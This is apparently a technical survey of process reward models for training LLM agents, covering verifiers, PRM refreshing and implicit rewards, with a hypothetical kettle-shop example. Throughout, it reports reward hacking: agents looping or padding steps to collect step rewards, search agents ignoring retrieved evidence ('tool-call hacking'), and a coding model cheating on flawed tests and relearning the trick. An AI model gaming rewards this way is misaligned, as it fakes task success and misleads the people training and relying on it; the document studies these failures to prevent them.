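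The paper justifies its reward as potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the predicted success as the potential. Shaping guarantees that the optimal policies under the original reward stay the same, but in the runs without verified answers that reward is zero, so every policy is optimal and the guarantee is uninformative. The guarantee would fail anyway, because the agent keeps the potential of its last state. The policy actually maximises the PRM's prediction that it will succeed. CRM removes the incentive to pad, but a policy can still exploit it by finding a wrong answer that the PRM scores highly.

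Counting only irretrievable mistakes as errors might suit agents better than labeling every wrong step, since an agent can undo some wrong clicks with the back button. Nobody appears to have tested this on web tasks, and the CRM paper's experiments were all in mathematics.

### How good is the verifier?

On a live website, the verifier is often a language model that decides from screenshots whether the agent succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three such verifiers with human labels on two sets of rollouts, 140 labelled by the researchers' own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators.

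| Verifier | Failures it accepted (own / outside labels) | Successes it rejected (own / outside labels) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, with GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The researchers designed the Universal Verifier themselves. It writes a list of criteria from the task before seeing what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. Giving the two older verifiers GPT-5.2 as well made them stricter but not much better overall. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's verifier accepted only 10% of failures on the first set, but it rejected 44% of successes.

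The effect of these error rates on a gate depends on how often the agent succeeds. When most attempts fail, even a verifier that rarely accepts a failure can let through a fair number. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts. At the rates from the first set, WebVoyager's verifier would correctly accept 15% of all attempts and wrongly accept 36%, so about 70% of the attempts that received step rewards would be failures. With the Universal Verifier, that share would be 6%, or 32% at the rates from the outside labels.

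Wrongly rejecting a third of successes is less dangerous than wrongly accepting failures. It wastes rollouts and slows learning, but an agent cannot exploit it to get more reward. A strict verifier is therefore probably a better gate than one that balances the two errors.

The human labels are uncertain too. The Universal Verifier agreed with the outside annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. When the annotators saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because the verifier had found a mistake they had missed. A low error rate on these sets is also weak evidence of how the verifier would perform on an agent that trains against it for thousands of steps, because the rollouts came from an existing web agent, Fara-7B, not from a policy optimised to fool this verifier.

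Rosset and colleagues call for separate outcome and process verdicts on each rollout. The outcome verdict is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned on the criteria, and the agent loses no points for obstacles outside its control. For example, if an agent is asked to buy a kettle that is sold out and reports this correctly, it gets a high process score and a failed outcome.

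If step rewards are given only when the task is verified as done, an agent that correctly reports an item as sold out gets nothing, just like an agent that runs ten laps to collect step rewards without finishing. A trainer could release the rewards for a high process score instead, but the agent would then be rewarded on tasks it had not completed, and might learn to run into obstacles on purpose. It seems safer to leave impossible tasks out of training, or to count a correct report of "sold out" as success on them.

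The Universal Verifier also checks separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra warranty in the cart. A simple database check for the kettle order would miss the warranty, and the agent would still receive its step rewards.

### Right answers from unused evidence

A verifier that judges only the final answer also fails to detect when a search agent looks something up, ignores what it finds and answers from memory. If the answer is right, the task is verified as done and the agent still collects its rewards for searching. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this *tool-call hacking*. They describe two symptoms: the agent relies on one or two tools whatever the question, and changing the content of the search results doesn't change its reasoning or answer.

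Their remedy makes the use of evidence checkable. Every passage a tool returns has an identifier. Before reasoning about a result, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the passages it will use. A step earns +1 if this statement is well formed and consistent and cites identifiers that exist, and −1 otherwise. The training code averages these rewards over the steps, so a longer search does not earn more.

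The citation reward alone would be easy to exploit, because an agent can call every result helpful and cite any passage in it. A second reward therefore tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. When the agent has called a result helpful, the training code degrades the cited passages and measures the probability of "helpful" again:

reward = probability before − probability after

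The agent earns 0.7 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and nothing if it stays at 0.9. This reward still tests the verdict and not the answer, so a policy could learn to react to damaged passages while still answering from memory. Ma and colleagues add a third reward for agreement between the final answer and the evidence, which partly addresses this problem.

During training, DeepResearcher, an earlier research agent, relied increasingly on a few tools, while the Proof-of-Use agent settled on a stable mixture. That fits the claim that the rewards reduced tool-call hacking, but calling varied tools does not prove that the agent used their results.

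Proof-of-Use schedules its rewards in the opposite order from Xu and colleagues. It begins with mostly process rewards and shifts gradually towards answer correctness, so the process rewards matter least at the end of training, when the policy has had the most practice at exploiting them. Xu and colleagues begin with outcome rewards alone and add process rewards later, when the policy can already answer many questions and needs them less to get started.

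## Does retraining the reward model on the agent's latest attempts keep it reliable?

Retraining the PRM on the agent's recent rollouts can correct wrong step scores, whereas gates and combining rules only limit what the agent can gain from them. In published agent experiments, retraining seems to help a little, but the PRM can learn from an exploit only after the agent has started using it.

### How a PRM goes out of date

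Suppose the kettle shop's trainer fits a PRM to 10,000 rollouts from the starting policy, and the agent circles between the results and a product page in only ten of them. The PRM can score circling too highly in those ten and still have a very low average error. Reinforcement learning makes highly scored actions more likely, so after a few hundred updates the agent may circle in half of its rollouts. Such rollouts made up only 0.1% of the PRM's training data, and because its parameters are frozen, nothing corrects its scores for them.

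The policy moves towards whatever the PRM overrates, whereas in ordinary distribution shift the data change for reasons unrelated to the model's errors. Retesting the PRM on its original held-out data would not reveal the problem, because those data contain hardly any loops. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models lose accuracy when the difficulty of the questions or the format of the reasoning changes, even if no policy is being trained against them.

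Retraining corrects scores that are too low less easily than scores that are too high. If the process reward model scores a log-in page too low, the policy stops visiting it, so later rollouts contain no examples that could raise the score.

### The refresh loop

Refreshing an explicit PRM takes four steps:

1. Sample rollouts from the current policy.
2. Label their steps.
3. Retrain the PRM on the new rollouts, alone or mixed with older ones.
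4. Resume training the policy against the new PRM, and repeat.

The labels determine which errors retraining can correct. Outcome labels give every step the result of its rollout, so they leave the same gap as a hard gate. The PRM still learns to reward circling if the agent buys the kettle afterwards.

Continuation labels can show whether a step changed the chance of success, but they require resetting the environment, which a live site does not allow. Zhang points out that giving a model the same text history again does not restore the environment. A judge model needs no resets, but if it approves harmless steps, it will also approve the tenth pass through the same loop each time the PRM is retrained, and the PRM will copy that mistake more accurately each time.

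DeepSeek's complaint that retraining takes extra resources applies most to loops that collect rollouts only for the PRM. If the policy's training already produces verified rollouts, the PRM can learn from the same batch. Scoring every step and updating a second model still take extra compute.

### AgentPRM's alternating rounds

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, ran this loop in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. Choudhury's method and the later one by Xi and colleagues are both called AgentPRM. The policy and the PRM both start from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

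In each round, the current policy produces 10,000 rollouts. The PRM learns to predict, for each action in a given state, the average discounted return of the rollouts that took that action there. Few states recur, so many of these averages come from a single rollout. The policy then trains for about 400 steps to prefer the higher-scored of two actions in the same state. This training never adds up scores, so a growing total like the one in the kettle loop cannot arise. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the previous round's policy, because that policy produced the PRM's training data.

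The table shows success on 134 unfamiliar tasks. In the last column, the agent proposed 16 actions at each step and took the one the PRM scored highest. For rounds 1 to 3, this was the PRM the policy had just trained against.

| Policy | Acting alone | Choosing among 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

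Success levelled off within each round. Choudhury attributes this to the policy exploiting the PRM outside its training data, and says retraining mitigates the problem. In a run that continued past 400 steps, success fell from 82% to 70% while the PRM's reward on validation data kept rising, which is direct evidence of exploitation.

However, no control run kept the first PRM for all three rounds, and other results suggest that an outdated PRM was only part of what limited the policy. Even after a round of training against the first PRM, the policy's success rose by 10.4 points when that PRM chose among 16 actions. Choudhury also repeated the first round with the same PRM but better exploration. Drawing half of the training states from an expert's rollouts raised success to 82%, and prompting the agent to try different strategies raised it to 84%. Round 2 reached 85.8%, so much of its gain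 may have been possible without retraining the PRM.

Retraining the PRM on too little data can also hurt performance. In another run with a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, success dropped from about 64% to 32% before recovering, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the PRM. Learning was much steadier when the targets also included value estimates fitted to 70,000 rollouts from a reference policy. Retraining more often leaves fewer new rollouts for each PRM, unless the trainer collects more.

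### A frozen and an updated reward model compared

In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed reward model against one that learned from each new batch, a comparison that AgentPRM lacks. They trained agents with each model in ALFWorld and in OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop computer.

| | Fixed | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld tasks solved, familiar / unfamiliar kinds | 51.1% / 59.3% | 55.6% / 61.8% |
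| OSWorld tasks solved, familiar / unfamiliar kinds | 48.3% / 19.8% | 49.6% / 20.0% |
| Steps judged correctly, ALFWorld | 47.0% | 52.4% |
| Steps judged correctly, OSWorld | 86.0% | 88.7% |

Updating the reward model helped in every row, but the gain on familiar OSWorld tasks was only about three tasks out of 230. The step judgments treated as correct came from a stronger model's majority vote, so the measure based on them inherits any bias that model has. Both versions also included verified outcomes in the policy's reward, and the version with a fixed reward model improved on the untrained agent. The experiment therefore shows that updating can improve an already useful signal, but not whether it can correct a policy that has begun to exploit its reward model.

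The update rule gives some reason for doubt. The reward model votes three times on each step, with +1 for progress and −1 for none or an error. The outcome is also +1 or −1:

step reward = outcome + average vote

reward for a vote = step reward × vote

Suppose the agent circles in the kettle shop and fails, and two of the three votes approve of a lap. The step reward is −1 + 0.33 = −0.67. Each approving vote gets a reward of −0.67 and the dissenting vote gets +0.67, so the reward model learns to disapprove. If all three votes approve, the step reward is −1 + 1 = 0 and every vote gets a reward of 0.

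When the votes on a step are unanimous, the reward model learns nothing from them, even if the outcome is a success, because the training code compares each vote only with the others on the same step. If the reward model wrongly approves of a lap 90% of the time, the votes will disagree on about 27% of laps, but if it does so 99% of the time, they will disagree on only 3%. This rule is therefore slowest to correct the errors that a policy can exploit most reliably, unless training on other steps also helps correct them.

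Wang and colleagues also varied how much the reward model's own votes counted in its training. Quadrupling their weight improved its judgments of steps from 55.5% to 57.4%, but reduced its accuracy in predicting outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%.

### Written criteria that change with the agent

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, trained search agents with a reward model that writes three criteria for each action, such as whether a query targets the right person. It scores the action on each criterion from −1 to 1, and the average is the step's reward. After every batch, training adjusts the model to reduce this error:

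error = (sum of step scores − outcome)²

Ten laps in the kettle shop that score 12 but end without a purchase would give an error of 144, so the rule directly penalises inflated totals. But the error pushes every score in the rollout down equally, including the score for a sensible first search, which may explain why the intermediate scores stayed weak. Tian and colleagues found that final answers from successful rollouts outscored those from failed rollouts 82–87% of the time, but searches did so only 58–65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The retrained model had mostly learned to recognise good answers, which the verifier could already do.

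Training two models at once can become unstable, because each changes the other's target. The researchers first trained the policy on outcomes alone for a few epochs, so that the reward model could adapt to the new rollouts. A KL penalty kept the reward model's written criteria close to their original style. Without this penalty, the reward model might write meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores.

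ARCO's accuracy was 1.6 to 10.0 percentage points higher than that of the frozen PRM of Xi and colleagues across six combinations of model and benchmark. It beat the better of two agents trained only on correct answers by a smaller margin, 1.4 to 2.8 points on 500 questions. We don't know how much retraining the reward model contributed, because the frozen PRM differs from ARCO in several other ways and no ablation froze ARCO's own reward model. The agents could search only three or six times per question, which left little room for loops.

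The stage that used step rewards took between 1 hour 22 minutes and 15 hours 29 minutes to reach its best checkpoint. On one benchmark, a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters worked as well as one with 4 billion, but took about as long. Tian and colleagues note that the overhead grows with the length of the task.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, keep the judge model fixed and change only its criteria. ARBOR scores whole rollouts of a search agent, so it is not strictly a PRM. The criteria go through a cycle:

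- **Drafting.** A language model compares the best attempt in a group with the worst and the runner-up, and describes what the better search behaviour was.
- **Admission.** A draft must give the attempts in its group different scores, and those scores must not correlate negatively with answer quality.
- **Merging.** Once eight drafts accumulate, the language model combines them into general criteria. The pool holds at most six, and two are active at a time.
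- **Retirement.** A criterion leaves the pool if it repeatedly fails to distinguish attempts, or if its lifetime correlation with answer quality turns negative.

Compared with GRPO on outcomes, ARBOR raised average accuracy, as scored by a judge model, by 2.0 to 4.2 points and exact matches by 1.5 to 2.0. Merging after 4, 8 or 16 drafts beat GRPO, and 8 worked best. With a threshold of 32, the criteria lagged behind the policy and performance dropped. Discarding each criterion after a single use also lowered accuracy, by 1.0 to 2.7 points.

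Retiring a criterion could be slow, though, because one that tracked answer quality for a hundred uses might need roughly as many bad uses before its lifetime correlation turned negative. The criteria also have the most influence when every attempt in a group fails and there is no success to contradict a bad criterion. They created a difference in reward in 54–61% of those groups.

### Old tricks and old data

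Retraining the reward model may correct a score without removing the policy's ability to exploit it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three known loopholes. The model reached sustained cheating, which they defined as cheating on at least a quarter of attempts in two consecutive checks, after about 164 training steps.

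Around step 180, when the cheating rate was 40%, a copy of the model was switched to a complete set of tests, the equivalent of perfectly retraining the reward model. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When the flawed tests were brought back after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps.

The reward came from a test program, so a learned PRM might behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason to keep some exploited rollouts in the PRM's training data permanently. If the data for later refreshes contains no loops because the policy has stopped looping, the PRM could drift back to its old scores, and the policy might relearn the trick much faster than it first learned it.

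Keeping every old rollout also has drawbacks. After ten rounds of equal size, the latest policy would supply only a tenth of the data. Old labels can also go out of date, because a stronger policy might succeed 80% of the time from a step where a weak one succeeded 20% of the time. But a loop that earns no reward stays useful as a negative example for longer.

The rapid return of cheating is also a reason to consider restarting from a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common, though this repeats some training. AgentPRM, ARCO and RLAnything all continue from the current policy, and their published experiments do not compare this with restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

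Correcting one error can also lead the policy to exploit another. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the third, using it in 49–61% of attempts after 60 steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar shift in mathematics, where the policy turned to single-step solutions like those in the PURE runs once trivial answers disappeared.

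### Does the refresh come in time?

A refresh needs examples of the exploit, so it can at best stop the exploit from spreading. Suppose loops appear in 1% of rollouts at first and their share doubles every ten updates. By a refresh 20 updates later, they appear in 4% of rollouts, and by one 60 updates later, they appear in 64%. But a very early refresh may have too few examples to change the PRM's scores, since 1% of a thousand rollouts is only ten.

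Measured onsets vary widely:

| Training run | Exploitation became visible |
|---|---|
| Film-editing agent, constant weight on step rewards (Zhao and colleagues) | After update 30 |
| Mathematics, PRMs that write out their judgments (*ScalePRM*) | Within 50–100 steps |
| Coding, flawed tests (Beigi and colleagues) | Step 164 |
| Mathematics, outcome reward model (*ScalePRM*) | Step 400, suddenly |
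| ALFWorld, PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts (Choudhury) | After step 400 |

A step in one run may involve many more rollouts than a step in another, so no single retraining interval suits every run. In the two *ScalePRM* runs, which had no checks on answer format, the policy attempted the given problem, then added and solved an unrelated one, and the reward models gave the second solution the maximum score. AgentPRM's interval of 400 steps would have been far too long for the first of those runs. ARCO, RLAnything, and implicit reward models such as PRIME and iStar update on every batch, which keeps the delay as short as the data allow.

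A trainer could test the old PRM on each batch of verified rollouts to decide when to retrain it, rather than follow a fixed schedule. If the rollouts with the highest step scores no longer succeed more often than the others, retraining is overdue. This problem may not be visible from the step scores alone. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, and all of their scores kept rising.

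To show whether refreshing the PRM prevents exploitation or only ends it, an experiment would need to record when an exploit first appears, when the PRM's score for it falls, and when the policy abandons it. It would also need a comparison run that trains against a frozen PRM for the same number of updates. If the exploit never rises above a few percent of rollouts, refreshing effectively prevents exploitation. If it reaches 40% before each correction, the quality of the final agent depends on when training stops. The papers on AgentPRM, RLAnything, ARCO and ARBOR do not report the delays between these events. With a refreshed PRM, a policy would probably need more than the 20 steps that the coding model took to give up most of its cheating, because the complete tests corrected every known loophole at once.

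A trainer who cannot retrain the PRM quickly enough can stop using it early, so that it has to stay reliable for less time. Zhao and colleagues reduced the weight of their step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30, when outcomes had begun to fall in the constant-weight run, and then trained on outcomes alone.

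## How do implicit process rewards work, and can an agent exploit them?

An implicit process reward compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same action. The first is a reference model, and the second usually starts as a copy of it and then learns from rollouts labelled only by outcome. An action earns a positive reward if the second model gives it a higher probability than the reference does. Because nobody has to label steps, a trainer can update this kind of process reward model on every batch of verified rollouts.

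### One score, divided among the steps

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start from a model that scores only complete responses. They define the score as a scaled log ratio:

score = β × log(PRM's probability of the response / reference model's probability of it)

The constant β sets the scale, and they used 0.05. Training raises the scores of correct responses and lowers those of incorrect ones.

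A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each successive token. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so every token contributes its own log ratio to the score. A step's reward is the total for its tokens:

step reward = β × log(PRM's probability of the step / reference model's probability of it)

Suppose an agent on the kettle's product page has three possible actions:

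| Action | Reference model | Implicit PRM | Log ratio | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.69 | +0.035 |
| Read the reviews | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Go back to the results | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −0.055 |

Yuan and colleagues also prove what the running total of these rewards means. Up to any step, it equals

β × log(average of exp(final score / β))

where the average covers all the ways the reference model could continue from that step. This result lies between the plain average of the final scores and the highest of them, and a smaller β moves it towards the highest. The researchers argue that this should make it more accurate than labels from sampled continuations, which overestimate a step if one success is enough and underestimate it if a weak policy rarely succeeds.

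At β = 0.05, though, the total is close to the maximum. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, a step from which half the continuations succeed is worth 0.97, and a step from which one in a hundred succeeds is still worth 0.77. The proof also concerns the PRM's own final scores, not the true outcomes. If the PRM overrates some kind of finished rollout, it also overrates the steps leading to it.

The researchers tested PRMs by using them to choose among several answers to mathematics problems. An implicit PRM trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no labels, averaged 48.4% accuracy. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on continuation labels, averaged 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation to build. Adding step labels to an implicit PRM did not improve accuracy further.

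Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, skip reward-model training. They score an agent's steps by the log ratio between a policy already trained with reinforcement learning and its reference policy, and report better results than with dedicated reward models. These scores would reflect any bad habits from that training, so if the policy had learned to loop, loops would probably score highly.

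### PRIME updates the PRM on every batch

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built the idea into a training algorithm called PRIME. The policy, the PRM and the reference all start as the same model, so every implicit reward is zero at first. Each round then has seven steps:

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 mathematics or coding problems.
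2. A verifier gives each mathematics answer 1 or 0, and each program the share of tests it passes.
3. The training code drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, this leaves problems with a mix of correct and incorrect responses.
4. The PRM and the reference model compute a log ratio for every token.
5. The PRM trains on the verified outcomes of the same responses.
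6. The training code subtracts a baseline, taken from the other responses to the same problem, from each outcome reward and each token's implicit reward. It then adds up the implicit rewards from each token to the end of the response, and adds the outcome part to get the token's advantage.
7. The policy trains on these advantages with PPO's loss.

After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained on outcome rewards alone. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531, mostly because of the update to the process reward model, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. At this scale, that largely answers DeepSeek's objection that retraining a reward model requires too many resources.

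Cui and colleagues also tested whether updating the PRM matters. They trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 extra responses from other models, then froze it in one run and kept updating it in another. The frozen PRM was highly accurate at first in telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but became steadily less so as the policy changed. The updated PRM became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better. A PRM that started as a plain copy of the policy did best, perhaps because it had learned only from the policy's own responses.

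In another test, updating the PRM before it scored each batch, instead of afterwards, made its scores more accurate but left the policy's training reward about the same.

Another experiment used the implicit PRM only as a baseline, which predicts how well a response is going. This is safer, because a baseline computed before an action cannot reward the policy for choosing that action. With PPO, the average score was 35.8% without an implicit PRM, 36.6% with it as the baseline, and 39.4% with it as a source of rewards. Most of the benefit therefore came from using it as a source of rewards, which a policy can exploit.

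### iStar gives each action one reward

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted implicit process rewards to agents in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* and called their method iStar. They argue that rewarding every token separately adds too much noise to long rollouts, so iStar gives a single reward to each action together with the reasoning written before it.

The agent attempts each task eight times. The PRM learns from pairs of attempts in which one had a better outcome. It trains with DPO's loss, which widens the gap between the two attempts' total log ratios. The loss counts only text the agent wrote, not text from the pages it visited. The reference is the policy from just before the update, so it changes as the policy does.

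Each step's advantage has two parts:

advantage = rollout's outcome advantage + (step reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation in the second part cover all the steps in all eight attempts.

The researchers tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong move can be irreversible. These results are averages of three runs, with the spread between runs where two methods are close:

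| Training method | WebShop tasks solved | VisualSokoban puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| RLOO, outcomes only | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO, outcomes only | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | – |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same state | 84.1% (± 3.9) | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% (± 2.8) | 91.7% |

RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of the others. Adding iStar to RLOO raised WebShop success by 9.1 points, a fairly convincing gain, but iStar's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the spread between runs. All the figures come from each run's best validation score, so they would not show whether a policy got worse later.

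Liu and colleagues also trained agents for SOTOPIA, in which two language models play characters with private goals. GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. In hard scenarios, iStar raised the score of a Llama model trained with GRPO from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

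The ablations used one run each:

| Reward | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only (RLOO) | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Outcomes + the puzzle's own step rewards | – | 87.5% |
| Outcomes + implicit rewards, added before computing advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Outcomes + a separate implicit reward for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

The researchers conclude from the third row that training should gate step credit by final success to prevent exploitation. iStar has no such gate because it adds the step advantage to the outcome advantage. In a group of four attempts with one success, each failure has an outcome advantage of −0.5. If a step in a failed attempt has an implicit reward one standard deviation above the mean, its step advantage is +1 and its total is +0.5, so the policy learns to repeat it. If every attempt fails, the implicit rewards alone determine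 which steps the policy learns to repeat.

### Do extra steps pay?

An ordinary PRM that gives every step a positive score rewards padding. Implicit rewards behave differently. If the agent on the product page chooses its action with the reference model's probabilities, its average reward is

0.2 × 0.035 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−0.055) = −0.010

This is an instance of a general rule:

average reward for actions sampled from the reference = −β × KL(reference, PRM)

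The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is never negative. An extra step from the reference policy therefore lowers the reward on average, or leaves it unchanged if the two models agree. Twenty steps like this one would lower it by 0.19.

The PRM also cannot give a high total to most rollouts, because its probabilities must add up to 1. If half of the reference model's rollouts succeed, the PRM can at most double the probability of all of them, so if they all receive the same total, it can be at most 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035. The kettle shop's original PRM had no such limit and could give every looping rollout a 12.

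This protection weakens when the policy moves away from the reference. The average reward then becomes

β × [KL(policy, reference) − KL(policy, PRM)]

which is positive once the policy is closer to the PRM than to the reference. If the agent copied the PRM's probabilities on the product page, it would earn 0.008 per step on average, and extra steps would pay. PRIME's default reference is the starting model, so the policy can drift a long way from it. Cui and colleagues got similar training rewards when they used the current policy as the reference, so the safer choice seems to cost little.

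iStar's reference moves with the policy, which makes the average negative again in every new batch. It also limits what an established habit can earn. If the policy already goes back to the results 90% of the time, the PRM cannot raise that probability above 1, so the largest possible reward is 0.05 × log(1 / 0.9) = 0.005. A rarer action can still earn more. If the PRM wrongly doubles the probability of going back from 0.3 to 0.6, each return earns 0.035 until the policy catches up.

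Subtracting the group mean then removes the penalty on average steps. If the mean step reward is −0.010, as above, subtracting it adds 0.010 to every step, so an average step now gets 0. Reading the reviews, which got 0 before, now gets +0.010. PRIME sums the adjusted rewards to the end of the response, so in a run of twenty such neutral steps, the last nineteen would add 0.19 to the return of the first. PRIME subtracts the mean for each token rather than each step, but the arithmetic is the same.

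iStar does not add up its step advantages, so later padding cannot increase the credit for earlier steps. However, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. With the product page's probabilities, the standard deviation is 0.032, and reading the reviews gets an advantage of about +0.29. The limits on the size of implicit rewards also lose much of their force, because the division rescales small rewards and large ones alike.

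Cui and colleagues describe their implicit reward as potential-based shaping, with the running total of the reward as the potential. But as with conditional reward modelling, shaping is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged here, because the return still includes the potential of the last state. That potential is the PRM's score for the whole response.

Neither PRIME nor iStar uses a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. In the published version of the iStar paper, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that successful agents may need to behave very differently from the original language model.

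### Sensitivity to wording

An implicit PRM can also respond to the wrong features of a step. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the language model's internal representation of the response, using the same starting models, data and loss for both. The implicit models were usually less accurate at ranking test responses, whether ordinary, paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds, the implicit models did as well or better.

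The researchers attribute the difference to how the models learn. Raising an implicit reward means raising the probability of particular tokens, so a response with the same meaning but different words may gain no reward or even lose some. An explicit model is more likely to score the two responses similarly because its internal representations of them are similar.

The study tested complete responses rather than individual steps, and it did not train a policy against the models. Its finding is still a concern for agents because in iStar, a step's reward covers both the reasoning and the click, and the reasoning is often much longer. An agent might therefore raise its reward by rewording its reasoning while making the same useless click.

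Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, identify another weakness, which is that training checks only the total reward for a complete response, but the policy receives each step's share. A total of 0.6 over three steps could be split as 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 or as 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, and both splits fit the outcome label equally well. The proof by Yuan and colleagues would determine the correct split if the PRM scored every possible continuation correctly, but training covers only a few of them.

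Their alternative, prefix-value learning, trains the PRM to predict the outcome from every partial response. A step's reward then comes from the change in the running total. The table compares the methods on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors in mathematical solutions, and gives the trained policies' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | F1, ordinary implicit PRM | F1, prefix values | Policy, outcomes only | Policy, PRIME | Policy, outcomes + prefix values |
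|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

Prefix values were much better at finding errors, although the two methods were nearly equal at ranking complete responses on three of the four models. This supports the argument that an implicit PRM's total reward can be right while its step rewards are wrong. But the ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the PRMs' training data, which may explain some of the gap. PRIME beat outcome rewards on only two of the four models, a weaker result than Cui and colleagues reported.

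Prefix-value learning may bring back an incentive to pad responses. During training, it divides the running total by the number of tokens, but the policy's rewards come from the undivided total. If this average stays at 0.5 as a promising response gets longer, the total grows by 0.5 with every token. Standardising the rewards reduces this effect, but a promising response could still gain from extra tokens.

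### Sharing out a fixed reward

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, found that token rewards were also unstable during training. They trained models to hold conversations with simulated users, for example as a mathematics tutor. The rewards for identical tokens, including words like "with" and "please", swung up and down from one update to the next. When the researchers added up the token rewards in each turn, the ranking of the turns settled quickly. In one tutoring conversation, the model's first reply had the highest reward from the twentieth update onwards. A policy can learn more consistently from a stable ranking, although the ranking could still be wrong.

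A second version of their method uses the turn totals only to divide up the outcome reward:

turn reward = outcome × exp(turn total / η) / (sum of exp(turn total / η) over all turns)

The temperature η controls how unequal the shares are. Suppose three turns have implicit totals of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, η is 0.1 and the outcome is 0.8. The shares are 87%, 12% and 2%, so the turns get rewards of about 0.69, 0.09 and 0.01.

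The shares always add up to 1, so extra turns cannot increase the total reward. In the kettle shop, a purchase would earn 1 in total with or without ten laps beforehand, and looping without buying would earn nothing. If the shares were equal, each step of a direct purchase would earn 0.25, and each step of a 22-step purchase would earn 0.045. The method therefore has the benefits of both a hard gate and a bounded total. A PRM error can still give a useless turn too large a share, and there is no reward to divide when every attempt fails.

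The researchers report better results than with outcome rewards alone, token-level implicit rewards, or a judge model. They tested on conversations rather than web tasks, which give an agent more opportunity to repeat itself.

### Has anyone measured exploitation?

None of these studies was designed to measure how much a policy can raise its implicit reward without doing the task. They mainly report task success or a reward model's accuracy on fixed data. The falling accuracy of PRIME's frozen PRM shows that its rewards became less reliable, but it doesn't show how much the policy gained from the errors.

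Liu and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for agents. During training with iStar, the implicit step rewards rose first and task success followed, while rollouts got shorter. An agent that was looping to collect step rewards would probably have produced longer rollouts. But the reward included verified outcomes throughout, so the experiment does not show how well the implicit rewards would work without them.

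Yuan and colleagues report results that come close to demonstrating the danger, though they do not present them that way. An implicit PRM is still a language model, so they had their PRMs solve mathematics problems directly. The reference model solved 45.2% of them. The PRM trained with DPO, which was the best at choosing among answers, solved only 25.8%, and the one trained with cross-entropy solved 28.6%. The only PRM that solved more than the reference model did, with 46.6%, was the worst at choosing answers.

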